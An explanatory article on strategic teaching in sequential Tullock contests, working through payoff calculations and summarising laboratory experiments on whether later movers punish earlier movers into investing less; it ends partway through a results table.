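# Strategic teaching in sequential games: how later movers push earlier movers to invest less

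## What strategic teaching is, shown in a two-player contest

Strategic teaching means giving up payoff now in a repeated game to change what an opponent will do later, expecting to gain from the change. In simpler accounts of repeated play, each player learns from past rounds and then does as well as possible in the current one. A player who understands that the opponent is learning can instead act so that the opponent learns something that benefits the player.

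One form of strategic teaching arises in sequential games, in which some players choose after seeing what others have chosen. The earlier mover commits an investment, such as effort in a contest or output in a market with two sellers. If the later mover responds aggressively to high investments, even though this lowers its own payoff, the earlier mover may conclude that high investments are unprofitable and invest less in future rounds. Nelson and Ryvkin (2025), in *Contests with sequential moves*, raised this possibility after running laboratory contests in which later movers responded aggressively and earlier movers learned to invest less. They also offered other explanations, and much of the work on the subject is about distinguishing between them.

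The term "strategic teaching" comes from research on learning in games around 2000. Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, credit the idea to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 1998 book, *The Theory of Learning in Games*, and to Camerer, Ho and Chong's *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (2002, first version dated April 2000). EWA stands for experience-weighted attraction, a rule for how players learn.

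### A contest for a prize of 144

A small game from an experiment in *Competing for market shares* (Hörtnagl, Kerschbamer and Stracke, 2019) shows how teaching works and what it costs. Two players compete for shares of a prize of 144. Each player's share is their investment divided by the total invested, and both pay for their investments regardless of the shares they receive. If neither invests, they split the prize equally.

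Two firms that advertise to the same customers, in a market that does not grow, are in roughly this position. If one spends 60 and the other 20, the first gets three quarters of the prize, or 108, and keeps 48 after paying for its advertising. The second gets 36 and keeps 16. In general a firm that invests x against a rival's y earns

144 · x / (x + y) − x.

Advertising in this market only moves customers from one firm to the other, so every unit spent lowers the firms' combined profit by one unit. If both spent nothing, they would earn 72 each.

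Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. In many experiments the players compete for the whole prize instead, and a player's share is the probability of winning it. The two versions are equivalent for players who care only about average earnings. The version with shares is better for studying aggressive replies because, as Hörtnagl and colleagues point out, such a reply in a lottery hurts the earlier mover only with some probability, while the later mover always pays for it.

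Now let one firm move first. The later mover sees the investment x and looks for its best response, the choice that gives it the highest payoff in the current round given what the other has done. One more unit of its own investment y adds 144x / (x + y)² to its part of the prize and costs 1. It should keep adding units until the gain has fallen to 1, which happens when (x + y)² = 144x. Taking the square root of both sides gives x + y = 12√x, so the best response is

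y = 12√x − x.

Against an investment of 144 or more the best response is to stay out and invest nothing.

A firm's best response rises and then falls as its rival spends more. Against a rival spending 4, the firm needs to spend only 20 to take most of the market. The best response peaks at 36, then drops because winning market share has become too expensive.

The earlier mover can work this out in advance. If it invests x, the two investments will total 12√x, so its share of the prize will be 144x / (12√x) = 12√x and its profit will be 12√x − x. This equals 36 − (√x − 6)², which is largest when √x = 6, so the earlier mover does best by investing 36. The later mover then also invests 36, and each gets half the prize and earns 72 − 36 = 36.

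Economists call a prediction reached by working backwards in this way a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The later mover chooses its best response to whatever the earlier mover did, and the earlier mover anticipates this when choosing.

The table shows what happens at other investments if the later mover always best responds. The later mover's payoff is then (12 − √x)².

| Earlier mover invests | Later mover's best response | Earlier mover earns | Later mover earns |
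|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 25 | 35 | 35 | 49 |
| 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 49 | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| 64 | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 |

The two middle columns are identical because both happen to equal 12√x − x. The last column shows why the later mover would teach, since it earns much more when the earlier mover invests less. The earlier mover's payoff varies much less. It stays between 32 and 36 for investments from 16 to 64 and falls to 20 at an investment of 100.

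Nash equilibrium is a weaker notion than subgame perfection, requiring only that each player's plan be the best one given the other's plan. Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, explain that subgame perfection demands best responses to every contingency, including those that nobody expects to occur. In the contest, suppose the later mover plans to reply with 32 if the earlier mover invests 16, and with 144 to anything else. An earlier mover who believes this will invest 16 and earn 32, since any other positive investment loses money. The later mover earns 64 and never has to carry out the threat. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame-perfect one, because a later mover who saw an investment of 36 would earn 36 by matching it and lose 28.8 by replying with 144.

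So in a single round, an earlier mover who thinks this way has no reason to believe the threat. In a repeated game, the later mover can carry out a milder version of the threat once or twice and let the earlier mover draw a conclusion.

### Why the order of moves makes no difference

If the two firms chose simultaneously, each would again invest 36 in equilibrium, since 36 is the best response to 36. In general, each player in a simultaneous contest with n players invests a fraction (n − 1)/n² of the prize, which is a quarter for two players (Hinnosaar 2024, *Optimal sequential contests*). A firm does equally well whether it moves first, second, or at the same time as its rival.

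This is unusual, because the order of moves matters in the standard models of competition between two firms. In those models, the later mover's best response steadily rises or steadily falls with the earlier mover's choice. If it falls, the earlier mover can choose a higher level and lead the later mover to choose a lower one. In the contest, the slope of the best response is 6/√x − 1, which is positive when x is below 36, negative when x is above 36, and zero at 36. Since 36 is the equilibrium, a small increase by the earlier mover from that point has almost no effect on the later mover's best response.

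If the earlier mover raises its investment by a larger amount, the later mover cuts back too little to make the increase worthwhile. For example, if the earlier mover goes from 36 to 49, the later mover only drops from 36 to 35. The earlier mover then earns 35. That is more than the roughly 34 it would have earned had the later mover stayed at 36, but less than the 36 it earned when both invested 36.

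Nelson and Ryvkin trace the result to a 1993 paper by Bruce Linster and point out that it does not hold when a third player is added. It also requires both players to care only about their own payoff. These two limits make the two-player contest useful in the laboratory, because any difference between how earlier and later movers behave must come from something other than the ordinary strategic value of moving first.

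### What one lesson costs

Suppose the earlier mover invests 64, perhaps to frighten the other firm off or because it likes being ahead. The later mover's best response is to invest 32. The earlier mover then gets two thirds of the prize, 96, and earns 32 after subtracting its investment. The later mover gets 48 and earns 16.

The later mover can match the 64 instead. Each firm then gets 72 and earns 8. Matching lowers the later mover's earnings by 8, from 16 to 8, and the earlier mover's by 24, from 32 to 8.

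If the earlier mover goes back to 36 in the next round, the later mover replies with 36 and earns 36, which is 20 more than the 16 it would have earned by putting up with another 64. The later mover gave up 8 once to teach this lesson, and it gains 20 in every round in which the earlier mover stays at 36 and would otherwise have stayed at 64.

The second half of that condition is somewhat doubtful. Against a later mover who best responds, an earlier mover earns 32 by investing 64 and 36 by investing 36, so it has a reason to invest less even without teaching. But the gain is only 4 a round, which is easy to miss. Once the later mover starts matching, the earlier mover earns 8 by investing 64 and 36 by investing 36, so the gain rises to 28. On this view, teaching mostly speeds up a change that would have benefited the earlier mover anyway, and the later mover should count as its return only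 the rounds of high investment that teaching cut short.

Below 36, the two firms' interests conflict. The later mover would like the earlier mover to invest only 16, because its best response would then earn it 64. The earlier mover would earn 32 there and prefers the 36 it gets by investing 36. To make 16 attractive, the later mover has to make the earlier mover's other investments less profitable, and it can do this while giving up little of its own payoff. If it answers an investment of 36 with 41, it earns 35.7 instead of 36, while the earlier mover's payoff drops from 36 to 31.3, slightly less than it could get by investing 16. In general, a small departure from a best response reduces a player's own payoff very little, while the opponent bears the full effect of every extra unit.

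The later mover would have to respond to every other investment in a similar way, and the earlier mover would have to notice. A drop of less than 5 in earnings is much harder to notice than a drop of 24, so a later mover who wants to teach has to choose between lessons that cost almost nothing and lessons that are hard to miss.

### When a lesson pays

Teaching benefits the teacher only if the players meet again, the learner responds to experience, and the teacher is patient enough to wait for the gains.

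Meeting again matters because the teacher bears the whole loss from teaching and gains only when it faces the same earlier mover again. Suppose a later mover faces an earlier mover drawn at random each round from a pool of ten. Teaching still lowers its payoff by 8, but it meets the same earlier mover only once in ten rounds on average, so its expected gain falls from 20 a round to 2. Other later movers get the rest. They may also undo the lesson, because when they best respond to an investment of 64, the earlier mover earns 32 instead of the 8 it earned against the teacher.

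In a large population, a player gains nothing by giving up payoff to shape an opponent's future play. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, describe a population whose members meet in new, anonymous pairs each period. A player there is unlikely to face the same opponent again for a long time, or to meet anyone that opponent has influenced, even indirectly. Experimenters use this contrast between random and fixed partners. In the experiment by Hörtnagl and colleagues, for example, subjects first played the contest once with a random partner and then twelve times with a fixed partner, and they knew which kind of partner they had.

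The learner's side is harder to specify, because there are many ways to respond to experience. Suppose the later mover invests 64. An earlier mover who expects the opponent to repeat its last investment will choose the best response to 64, which is 32. This is below the equilibrium, and the later mover, replying with about 36, earns about 40. An earlier mover who tries to work out the opponent's rule might conclude that the later mover matches every investment. It would then expect to earn 72 − x and would cut its investment as far as it could. An earlier mover who is certain that the later mover will always best respond in the end will treat the 64 as a mistake and change nothing.

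*Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) points out that opportunities for teaching remain even when the learner updates its beliefs rationally, and that these depend on the learner's initial beliefs. The paper also contains a result that complicates the definition of teaching. In some classes of games, a player with no plan to teach can manipulate an opponent who always best responds to past play. The player only has to copy whatever has earned the most, with occasional random departures.

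Patience is how much a player values later payoffs. Economists measure it with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payoff next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away is worth δ² times that payoff now. If a single lesson works at once, the player teaching it gives up 8 this round and gains 20 next round, so the lesson is worthwhile with even one further round if δ is above 0.4.

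The later mover often has to repeat the lesson, though. Suppose the earlier mover gives way only after k rounds of matching, and the game then continues forever. The later mover loses 8 in each of those k rounds and gains 20 in every round afterwards, so it gains overall if δᵏ is greater than 2/7. That requires a δ above 0.29 for one round of matching and above 0.66 for three. With a δ of 0.5, a later mover who had to match for three rounds would lose 14 in present value and gain back 5.

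A fixed number of rounds has much the same effect as impatience. Without discounting, the later mover gives up 24 in payoff over three lessons and needs two more rounds to recover it, so it should not begin teaching three lessons with only four rounds left.

People seem to weigh such costs and returns. Cason and colleagues ran two versions of a different repeated game and saw more teaching in the version where teaching cost less and paid more.

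### Other reasons for the same reply

A later mover who answers 64 with 64 may not care about the next round, since three motives other than teaching produce the same costly reply.

Reciprocity is the wish to reward kind acts and punish unkind ones for its own sake. A reciprocal later mover who sees the 64 as unkind pays 8 to take 24 away from the firm that chose it.

An inequality-averse player will give up some of their own payoff to reduce the difference between it and another player's. The later mover earns 16 from the best response, while the other player earns 32. Matching leaves both with 8, so the later mover gives up 8 to close a gap of 16.

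A relative-payoff preference, which economists also call spite, means caring about being ahead of the opponent as well as one's own payoff. If a later mover counted each unit the opponent earns as a loss of seven ninths of a unit, its best reply would be 64.

Nelson and Ryvkin also raise the simpler possibility of imitation. A later mover who is unsure how much to invest may assume that the earlier mover chose a reasonable amount and copy it.

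The earlier mover invested 64 and earned 8. If it learns from that, it will invest less next time, whether the later mover was teaching, punishing or copying. So a decline in earlier movers' investments over the rounds of an experiment shows that they learned something, but it is weak evidence that anyone set out to teach them.

The later mover's replies are more informative, particularly in rounds where one of the conditions for profitable teaching fails. In the last round of a series whose length both players know, matching a 64 still costs 8, and no later rounds remain in which to recover it. A later mover who understands this and matches anyway has a reason other than teaching.

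## Three-player contests with fixed roles

The suggestion that later movers teach earlier movers to invest less comes from an experiment by Nelson and Ryvkin, who used three players because the order of moves should then matter. Later movers who care only about their own earnings should back down when the first mover invests heavily, so the first mover has a reason to invest more than it would if everyone chose at once. In the laboratory, later movers mostly did not back down, and the predicted advantage of moving first largely disappeared.

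### Why a third player changes the prediction

The prize in the experiment is 240 points. If a player's rivals invest S between them, the player's best response is √(240S) − S, the two-player formula with a different prize. The best response peaks when S is 60. When all three players choose at once, each invests two ninths of the prize in equilibrium, or 53.3 points, so each player's rivals invest 106.7 between them, well past the peak. At that level, one more point from a rival lowers a player's best response by a quarter of a point, whereas a small increase at the two-player equilibrium left it unchanged.

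Nelson and Ryvkin took their predictions from Hinnosaar, who solved contests with any number of players and any order of moves. In Hinnosaar's solution, total investment rises when the players choose in more stages, and earlier movers invest more and earn more than later movers.

The usual way to solve such a game is to find the last mover's best response, substitute it into the previous player's problem, and continue back to the first mover. The algebra soon becomes unmanageable. With three players moving one at a time, the second mover's best response already contains cube roots. Hinnosaar instead works out, for each possible final total, how much the players must have invested before the last stage to reach it.

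Take the contest in which one player moves first and the other two then choose simultaneously. Call the final total T. A later mower's last point of investment just pays for itself when 240(T − y)/T² = 1, where y is its own investment, so y = T − T²/240. The two later movers together invest twice that. The first mover must therefore have invested whatever remains of T, which is

x = T²/120 − T.

Each x leads to a single total T, so the first mover can choose the T that maximizes its earnings, 240x/T − x. Substituting for x gives 3T − 240 − T²/120, which is largest at T = 180. The first mover then invests 90 and each later mover invests 45. The first mover earns 30 and each later mover earns 15, compared with 26.7 for each player if all three had chosen at once.

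Each additional stage requires one more step of the same kind. When two players move first and one follows, total investment is again 180, with each first mover investing 67.5 and the last mover 45. When the players move one at a time, total investment is 189.3, with the first player investing 86.2, the second 63.1 and the third 40.0.

Total investment rises with the number of stages because a player earns x(240/T − 1), which increases with its own investment x and decreases with the total T. If a player could invest more and make the others cut back by a larger amount, it would earn more and would keep raising its investment. In equilibrium, then, the others cut back by less than the first mover adds. The effect is large in bigger contests. Five players moving one at a time invest more in total than 24 players choosing simultaneously.

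### The experiment

Nelson and Ryvkin recruited 333 students at Florida State University and assigned each to one of four orders of moves: all three players at once, one player and then two, two players and then one, or one player at a time. Each student kept the same order for all 25 rounds. At every stage, players saw what earlier movers had invested.

Each player received 240 points a round and could invest any whole number of them. This was the lottery version of the contest, in which one player wins the whole prize. At the end the experimenters paid each student for one randomly chosen round, at 20 points to the dollar.

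The design's fixed roles and changing partners both bear on teaching. A student who began as a later mover stayed one for all 25 rounds and so could expect to benefit from any change in how earlier movers behaved. The computer divided the students into groups of nine and, every round, randomly formed three new trios within each group.

Students in each group of nine affected one another, so the statistical tests treat each group as one observation. With nine or ten observations for each order of moves, many of the differences below are hard to distinguish from chance.

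### Less investment with more stages

Total investment moved in the opposite direction to the prediction.

| Order of moves | Predicted total | Observed, all 25 rounds | Observed, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 160 | 254.5 | 239.8 |
| One, then two | 180 | 230.7 | 209.7 |
| Two, then one | 180 | 219.8 | 197.3 |
| One at a time | 189.3 | 206.5 | 181.6 |

The differences between neighbouring rows are not statistically significant, but the downward trend across all four rows is significant in the later rounds. Total investment over the 25 rounds was above the prediction in every contest, although the difference could easily be chance in the contest where players moved one at a time. Such overinvestment is common in contest experiments. It faded in every contest with more than one stage, and by the last five rounds only the players who chose simultaneously still invested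 significantly more than the equilibrium total.

The investments by role show where the prediction failed.

| Order of moves | Player | Predicted | Observed, all rounds | Observed, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Each player | 53.3 | 84.9 | 79.9 |
| One, then two | First mover | 90.0 | 89.0 | 79.8 |
| | Each later mover | 45.0 | 70.8 | 65.0 |
| Two, then one | Each first mover | 67.5 | 75.7 | 67.6 |
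| | Last mover | 45.0 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| One at a time | First mover | 86.2 | 64.4 | 59.9 |
| | Second mover | 63.1 | 62.4 | 53.2 |
| | Third mover | 40.0 | 79.7 | 68.5 |

In the last five rounds, first movers did not invest significantly more than later movers in any of the contests. When players moved one at a time, the third mover invested the most on average, although in equilibrium it would invest less than half as much as the first mover.

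An earlier study, Nelson's *Deterrence in sequential contests* (2019), found more support for the theory. Nelson ran sequential contests with two and three players, and simultaneous versions of each for comparison. The three-player sequential contest had two first movers and one last mover, like two established political parties facing a possible newcomer. As the theory predicts, Nelson found evidence that the first movers deterred the last mover in the three-player contest, but no such evidence of deterrence in the two-player contest. The study appeared in a journal in 2020, and Nelson and Ryvkin reused its data for the simultaneous contest and the contest with two first movers.

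The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Over all rounds, the last mover invested 68.3, well below the 84.9 that players invested when all three chose at once. This gap resembles deterrence, but in the theory first movers deter the last mover by investing more than they would in a simultaneous contest. Here the two first movers invested less, 75.7 each. The last mover also invested 23 points more than the theory predicts.

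### The joy of winning

Players in the simultaneous contest invested about 50% more than the equilibrium amount even at the end, so some of the overinvestment is unrelated to the order of moves. To account for this, Nelson and Ryvkin assumed that players value winning itself as well as the money, which economists call the joy of winning.

They estimated the extra value of winning, w, from the simultaneous contest. If winning is worth w points on top of the 240-point prize, each player should invest 2(240 + w)/9. Investment averaged 79.94 in the last five rounds, which gives a w of 119.73. Players therefore behaved as if the prize were about 360 points.

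The correction multiplies every prediction by about 1.5, which leaves the predicted ordering of the contests unchanged but changes which players appear to deviate from the theory. In the contest with one first mover and two later movers, the corrected prediction is 134.9 for the first mover and 67.5 for each later mover. In the last five rounds, first movers invested an average of 79.8 and later movers 65.0. In the other sequential contests, too, the last mover's average investment fits the corrected prediction, while earlier movers invested far less than predicted.

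The correction assumes that winning is equally enjoyable in every position, which the experiment does not test. Nelson and Ryvkin acknowledge that winning may be more fun for the player who moves last. They chose not to let w vary by role because such a model could fit almost any pattern.

### What "aggressive" means here

If later movers invested about the predicted amount on average, the claim that they responded aggressively must refer to how their investments varied with those of earlier movers. Nelson and Ryvkin estimated this relationship in the first 20 rounds by fitting a curve that predicts later movers' investments from earlier movers' investments and their squares.

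In the contest with one first mover, the estimated reply to a first mover's investment of x is 62.72 + 0.091x + 0.000096x². The table compares this reply with the best responses of two later movers who respond to both the first mover and each other.

| First mover invests | Best response, money only | Best response, with joy of winning | Estimated reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54 | 85 | 68 |
| 90 | 45 | 78 | 72 |
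| 150 | 28 | 64 | 79 |

Both best responses fall as the first mover invests more, but the estimated reply rises slightly, so later movers were aggressive in the sense that they did not back down.

First movers invested 79.8 on average in the last five rounds. The best response to that is 47 if players care only about money and 80 if they also enjoy winning. Later movers invested 65, which is too much by the first standard and too little by the second.

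The estimates are also very noisy. The slope of 0.091 has a standard error of 0.107, so the data are consistent with a reply that does not depend on the first mover's investment. In the other contests the fitted curves rise and then fall, but almost none of the coefficients are statistically significant. The earlier investments account for at most 2.5% of the variation in the later ones, so they are almost no help in predicting how a particular later mover would reply.

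Later movers can remove the first mover's advantage if their investments respond little to the first mover's. Including the joy of winning, a first mover that invests 135, as the corrected theory recommends, earns 45 if the later movers back down to 67.5 each. Against the estimated replies it earns 33, and it could have earned 50 by investing 72.

Nelson and Ryvkin estimate that the first mover's best investment in this contest is 72. The idea is that first movers spend the first 20 rounds learning how later movers reply, so their investments should be close to the best ones by the last five rounds. They averaged 79.8, which is within the margin of error.

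In the other two sequential contests, first movers invested less than their estimated best. With two first movers, the estimated best investment was 83.1 each, and they invested 67.6. With players moving one at a time, the estimated best was 82.4, and first movers invested 59.9. Nelson and Ryvkin's 2024 preprint gave 68.5 instead of 82.4, which made the shortfall look smaller than in the published version. Neither shortfall is statistically significant, and the standard error on the 82.4 is 36.7, so the data give little indication of how much a first mover in that contest should have invested.

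Without the correction for the joy of winning, the best investments drop to 40.2, 47.9 and 37.0, and first movers in all three contests invested too much. The conclusion that first movers learned to respond well to later movers therefore holds only in the contest with a single first mover, and only with the correction.

### Who would gain from a lesson

Nelson and Ryvkin mention in one sentence that later movers "may be interested" in teaching, but they do not test it. Their design and averages still allow a rough check, starting with whether teaching would have been worth it.

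In the contest with one first mover, if the first mover invests 90 and one later mover invests 45, the other later mover earns 15 by best responding with 45, counting only money. If it matches the first mover's 90 to teach it to invest less, it earns 6, so teaching costs the later mover 9. Matching also reduces the first mover's earnings from 30 to 6 and those of the later mover who invested 45 from 15 to 3.

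Suppose the lesson works at once and the first mover cuts its investment to 53.3 from then on. Each later mover who meets it earns 26.7 instead of 15, a gain of 11.7. If the same three people stayed together, the teacher would recover the 9 points it gave up in the next round.

In all three sequential contests, random matching in groups of nine means that a later mover meets a given first mover in one round out of three on average. The teacher's expected gain drops to 3.9 a round, and it needs about three rounds to recover the cost. Two later movers benefit each time a first mover who has learned to invest less plays, but the teacher is one of them only a third of the time, so five sixths of the gain to later movers goes to others. Each later mover would do better still if one of the others did the teaching.

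This weakens the case for teaching but does not rule it out. A lesson that worked immediately in round 1 would earn back the later mover's loss many times over in the remaining 24 rounds, but a single lesson would probably not work. Each first mover meets six different later movers, so a later mover who always matched would supply only a sixth of the replies the first mover receives, compared with half if the trios had stayed together. The lottery makes the lesson even harder to notice. In the example above, matching lowers the first mover's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, and a player who judges by wins and losses would need many rounds to detect that.

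Later movers may have thought the return to teaching was even smaller than it was. Students in the contest with players moving one at a time read that the computer would match them with two other participants each round, but their instructions, which Nelson and Ryvkin reproduce, do not mention the groups of nine. In sessions with 18 students, a later mover who believed that anyone in the room could be their next partner would have put the chance of meeting a given first mover again at one in six.

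Standing firm cost later movers little, however. At the average investments in the last five rounds of the contest with one first mover, a later mover who invested 65 earned about 9.4 points and could have earned about 12 by investing 42. The difference of 2.6 points was worth 13 cents if that round was the one that counted for payment. A player might give that up to teach or to punish, or might not notice the loss.

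### Did earlier movers learn to invest less?

If later movers taught earlier movers to invest less, earlier movers should have cut their investment by more than players in the simultaneous contest. Players in that contest cannot teach one another in this way, because they choose without seeing anyone else's investment and so cannot respond to it within the round.

Investment also fell by 4.9 points in the simultaneous contest, from an average of 84.9 over all rounds to 79.9 in the last five, presumably as players learned that they were spending too much. First movers' investment fell by 9.2 points in the contest with one first mover, by 8.1 in the contest with two, and by 4.6 when players moved one at a time. Teaching can therefore explain at most about four points of the fall, and none of it when players moved one at a time. The first movers' averages have standard errors of between 6 and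 11 points.

The contest with players moving one at a time is the hardest to reconcile with the teaching account, because first movers invested least there. They invested 20.4 points less than players in the simultaneous contest over all rounds and 20.1 points less in the last five, so the gap did not widen. Either first movers learned caution from the later movers' replies in the first few rounds, or they were cautious from the start.

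Third movers in that contest see both earlier investments before they choose, so they are in the best position to teach. Their investment fell the most of any role, by 11.2 points. Teaching could explain this drop, since a later mover might well invest less once earlier movers had learned to do so. But third movers also began the furthest above their predicted investment, so they had the most overinvestment to correct.

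Replies in the final rounds would help separate these possibilities, but Nelson and Ryvkin estimate replies only from the first 20 rounds, pooled together. Their estimate doesn't show whether later movers were firmer in round 2 than in round 20, or whether they began to back down near the end.

### Reciprocity, caution and the gaps in the evidence

Nelson and Ryvkin prefer to combine two other explanations. Joy of winning explains the high investments when everyone moves at once. Reciprocity explains why later movers refuse to back down, and that refusal makes first movers cautious.

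They also discuss inequality aversion, which could lead a later mover in the example above to match the 90 and earn 6 rather than earn 15 and end up 15 points behind the first mover. Nelson and Ryvkin note that leaders and followers in duopoly experiments have shown similar caution and reciprocity, although total output was still higher when one firm moved first.

The estimated replies fit this explanation only loosely. A later mover who matches investments, for whatever reason, should invest about one more point for every point the first mover adds. The estimate for the contest with one first mover is about a tenth of a point. The strongest response in any of the contests is that of third movers to second movers, at about a third of a point when the second mover invests little, and it is not statistically significant. Matching would produce similar average investments across roles, but so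 would later movers who ignored what they saw and invested around 65 every time, or a mixture of people who match and people who back down.

First movers' caution is also hard to explain. Risk aversion does not consistently predict how much they invest, even though they move without knowing how the others will reply. Nelson and Ryvkin measured risk aversion at the start of each session by having students choose between pairs of lotteries. More risk-averse students invested less, but among first movers the effect was significant in only one of the three sequential contests, the one in which players moved one at a time.

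The authors designed the experiment to test the ordering of total investments and say that it "cannot address the underlying causes too deeply". They suggest longer games and separate measures of strategic sophistication, competitiveness and concern for others' payoffs.

They also point out that first movers rarely kept investing heavily for long enough to show how later movers would have reacted. Later movers might have escalated further or eventually given way, but Nelson and Ryvkin argue that total investment in the sequential contests would probably have risen either way, as the theory predicts. One way to find out how later movers would react is to have them state in advance their reply to every investment the first mover could make, including the high ones seldom tried.

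## Two-player contests with new partners and with the same partner

In *An experiment on sequential rent-seeking*, Weimann, Yang and Vogt (2000) ran a two-player contest in which the earlier mover had a much stronger reason to invest heavily than in the three-player contests. Economists use "rent-seeking" to mean spending resources to capture a prize that already exists. The later mover came out ahead, although the earlier mover should have.

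### A contest that favours the earlier mover

Weimann and colleagues changed the lottery contest by raising each investment to the power of 8, so that a player who invests x against a rival's y wins with probability x⁸/(x⁸ + y⁸). Small differences in investment then matter much more than in the ordinary contest. A player who invests 60 against 50 wins 81% of the time instead of 55%.

With a prize of 144, a later mover who invests t times the earlier mover's investment x earns 144t⁸/(1 + t⁸) − tx on average. This is positive only if x is below 144t⁷/(1 + t⁸), which is at most about 98.8, at t⁸ = 7. So in theory, an earlier mover who invests 99 should face no competition and keep 45.

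This advantage depends on a later mover who cares only about money and stays out when entering would just about break even. If the later mover replied to the investment of 99 with 126, it would win seven times out of eight. On average, it would lose almost nothing, and the earlier mover would lose 81 instead of gaining 45. In the ordinary contest, a later mover who matched an investment of 64 gave up 8 to reduce the earlier mover's payoff by 24.

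Modest investments are also risky for the earlier mover. If the earlier mover invests 16, the later mover's best response is to invest about 26, which wins 98% of the time. The later mover then earns about 115 and the earlier mover loses about 13, whereas each would have earned 56 if the later mover had also invested 16.

Fonseca (2007) reports in *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests* that earlier movers in the experiment tended to invest either very little or a great deal. When the investment was high, some later movers stayed out, but others invested so much that both players could expect to lose money. When it was low, some later movers matched it, but most took advantage of it. Weimann and colleagues attribute the players' failure to reach the efficient and fair outcome to the later mover's opportunity to exploit the earlier mover.

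If a later mover is known for exploiting low investments and punishing high ones, the earlier mover can do no better than invest zero, so this is the pattern a successful teacher would want. But it is poor evidence of teaching, because neither reply requires any thought about future rounds. Exploiting a low investment is the best response, and punishing an investment near 99 can cost almost nothing.

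### New partners every round

Fonseca used the ordinary lottery contest with a prize of 200, in which each player should invest 50 whatever the order of moves. Thirty students played the sequential version in sessions of ten, and another thirty played the simultaneous version. Students kept their roles for 30 rounds, and the computer re-paired earlier and later movers every round. Each session had five players in each role, so a later mover met the same earlier mover one round in five on average.

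In the last ten rounds, earlier movers invested 80 on average. Later movers tended either to outbid them or to drop out. Their replies were on average 54 above or below the best response, which reduced their expected earnings by 26 a round. Both roles earned about 15 a round, the same as players earned when they moved simultaneously.

A later mover gives up more by dropping out than by matching a high investment. The best response to an investment of 80 is to invest 46, which earns 27. Matching the 80 to teach the earlier mover to invest less earns 20, which is 7 less. Dropping out earns nothing and leaves the earlier mover with 120, instead of the 46 it would earn against a best response. A later mover who drops out therefore gives up 27 and teaches the earlier mover that high investments work.

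If the earlier mover learned from one match to invest 50 instead of 80, the later mover would gain 23 each time they met, or 4.6 a round on average, and would recover the 7 in about two rounds. Teaching could therefore have been worthwhile even with changing partners, if it worked quickly and other later movers did not undo it by dropping out.

Earlier movers did not learn to invest less, however. They invested 80 on average in the first ten rounds, 88 in the next ten and 80 in the last ten. Players in the simultaneous contest began at 120 and fell to 85. As in the three-player contests, earlier movers may have started out cautious or quickly become so, but by the end they invested nearly as much as players in the simultaneous contest.

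In another pair of contests, Fonseca made one player stronger, so that each unit it invested counted as much as two and a third of its rival's. If the stronger player moves first, it should invest 86 and the weaker player should stay out. In the late rounds, weaker later movers invested little or nothing about four times in ten, while many others replied with very large investments. The stronger earlier movers cut their average investment from 99 in the first ten rounds to 64 in the last ten. This may not be a result of teaching by later movers, because stronger players who moved at the same time as their rivals cut theirs by more, from 116 to 62.

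Fonseca suggests that inequality aversion explains much of the aggressive replying. Fonseca calculated the most that an inequality-averse later mover would invest, using the strongest dislike of being behind suggested by other experiments. Against an investment of 80, this limit is about 91. In the contest between equals, the average reply was close to the limit, and roughly a fifth of all investments in the experiment were too high for inequality aversion to explain.

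The limit is also loose. A later mover who matches 80 is no longer behind, so dislike of being behind would not lead it to go up to 91. So some of the replies that Fonseca counts as consistent with inequality aversion must have had another cause.

### Half the prize, and two ways to answer it

Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista again found a split between dropping out and outbidding in *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*. In their experiment, 176 students at the University of South Carolina kept the same role for 30 rounds and met new partners within groups of eight. Forty-eight of the students played a version in which the prize was worth 500 to both players, so each should have invested 125. In the other two versions, each player's prize was worth a different amount between 100 and 900, redrawn every round. Players knew both values in one of these versions and only their own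 in the other.

Earlier movers came to invest about half of what the prize was worth to them. With the 500-point prize, they averaged 452 over the first 15 rounds, about nine tenths of the prize, and 251 over the last 15. In the two versions with changing values, average investments were also about half of the prize's value, whether that value was high or low.

Later movers often followed one of two rules, either dropping out or investing just enough to have at least an even chance. Of the 360 replies in the last 15 rounds of the 500-point version, 86 gave the later mover a chance of winning of 10% or less, including 64 investments of zero. Another 33 replies matched the earlier mover's investment exactly, and 57 exceeded it by enough to give the later mover a 50% to 60% chance. These three groups make up just under half of the replies, and the rest are widely spread.

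Against an investment of 250, the later mover's best response is 104, which earns 43. Dropping out and matching both earn nothing, so the two rules reduce the later mover's earnings by the same amount. The earlier mover, though, earns 250 if the later mover drops out and nothing if it matches. If half the later movers dropped out and half matched, an earlier mover who invested 250 would earn 125 on average, the same as in equilibrium. Investing half the prize is therefore not an obvious mistake against a mixture of the two. In the experiment, that investment earned less than 125, and earlier movers lost 14 a round on average over the last 15 rounds. Later movers earned 55, though the difference between the roles is not statistically significant.

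Brookins and colleagues also found that earlier movers invested about 36 less after a win than after a loss, controlling for their previous investment and the value of the prize. Later movers showed no such pattern.

Earlier movers tended to invest more after a loss, which makes it harder for a later mover to teach in a lottery contest. A later mover who matches an investment of 250 instead of best responding raises the earlier mover's chance of losing from 29% to 50%. On average, this would have slightly increased the earlier mover's next investment. Earlier movers did invest less as the experiment went on, but so did later movers, and the experiment had no simultaneous contest for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

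### One round with a stranger

A contest for shares of the prize avoids this problem, because a high investment by the later mover always lowers the earlier mover's earnings. Hörtnagl and colleagues used such a contest, with a prize of 144, and had the same people play it both with new partners and repeatedly with the same partner.

The participants were 120 students at the University of Innsbruck. Eighty played the sequential contest, half of them as earlier movers, and 40 played the simultaneous one. Before starting, students spent about six minutes with a program that showed the payoffs for any pair of investments they entered. They then played one round with a randomly chosen partner. They knew the experiment had four parts, but learned only after that round that the second part was 12 more rounds of the same contest, all with one partner. Everyone kept the same role in both parts.

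The table shows the averages. In equilibrium every figure would be 36.

| | Invested, one round | Earned, one round | Invested, twelve rounds | Earned, twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier mover | 29.0 | 11.2 | 36.6 | 27.1 |
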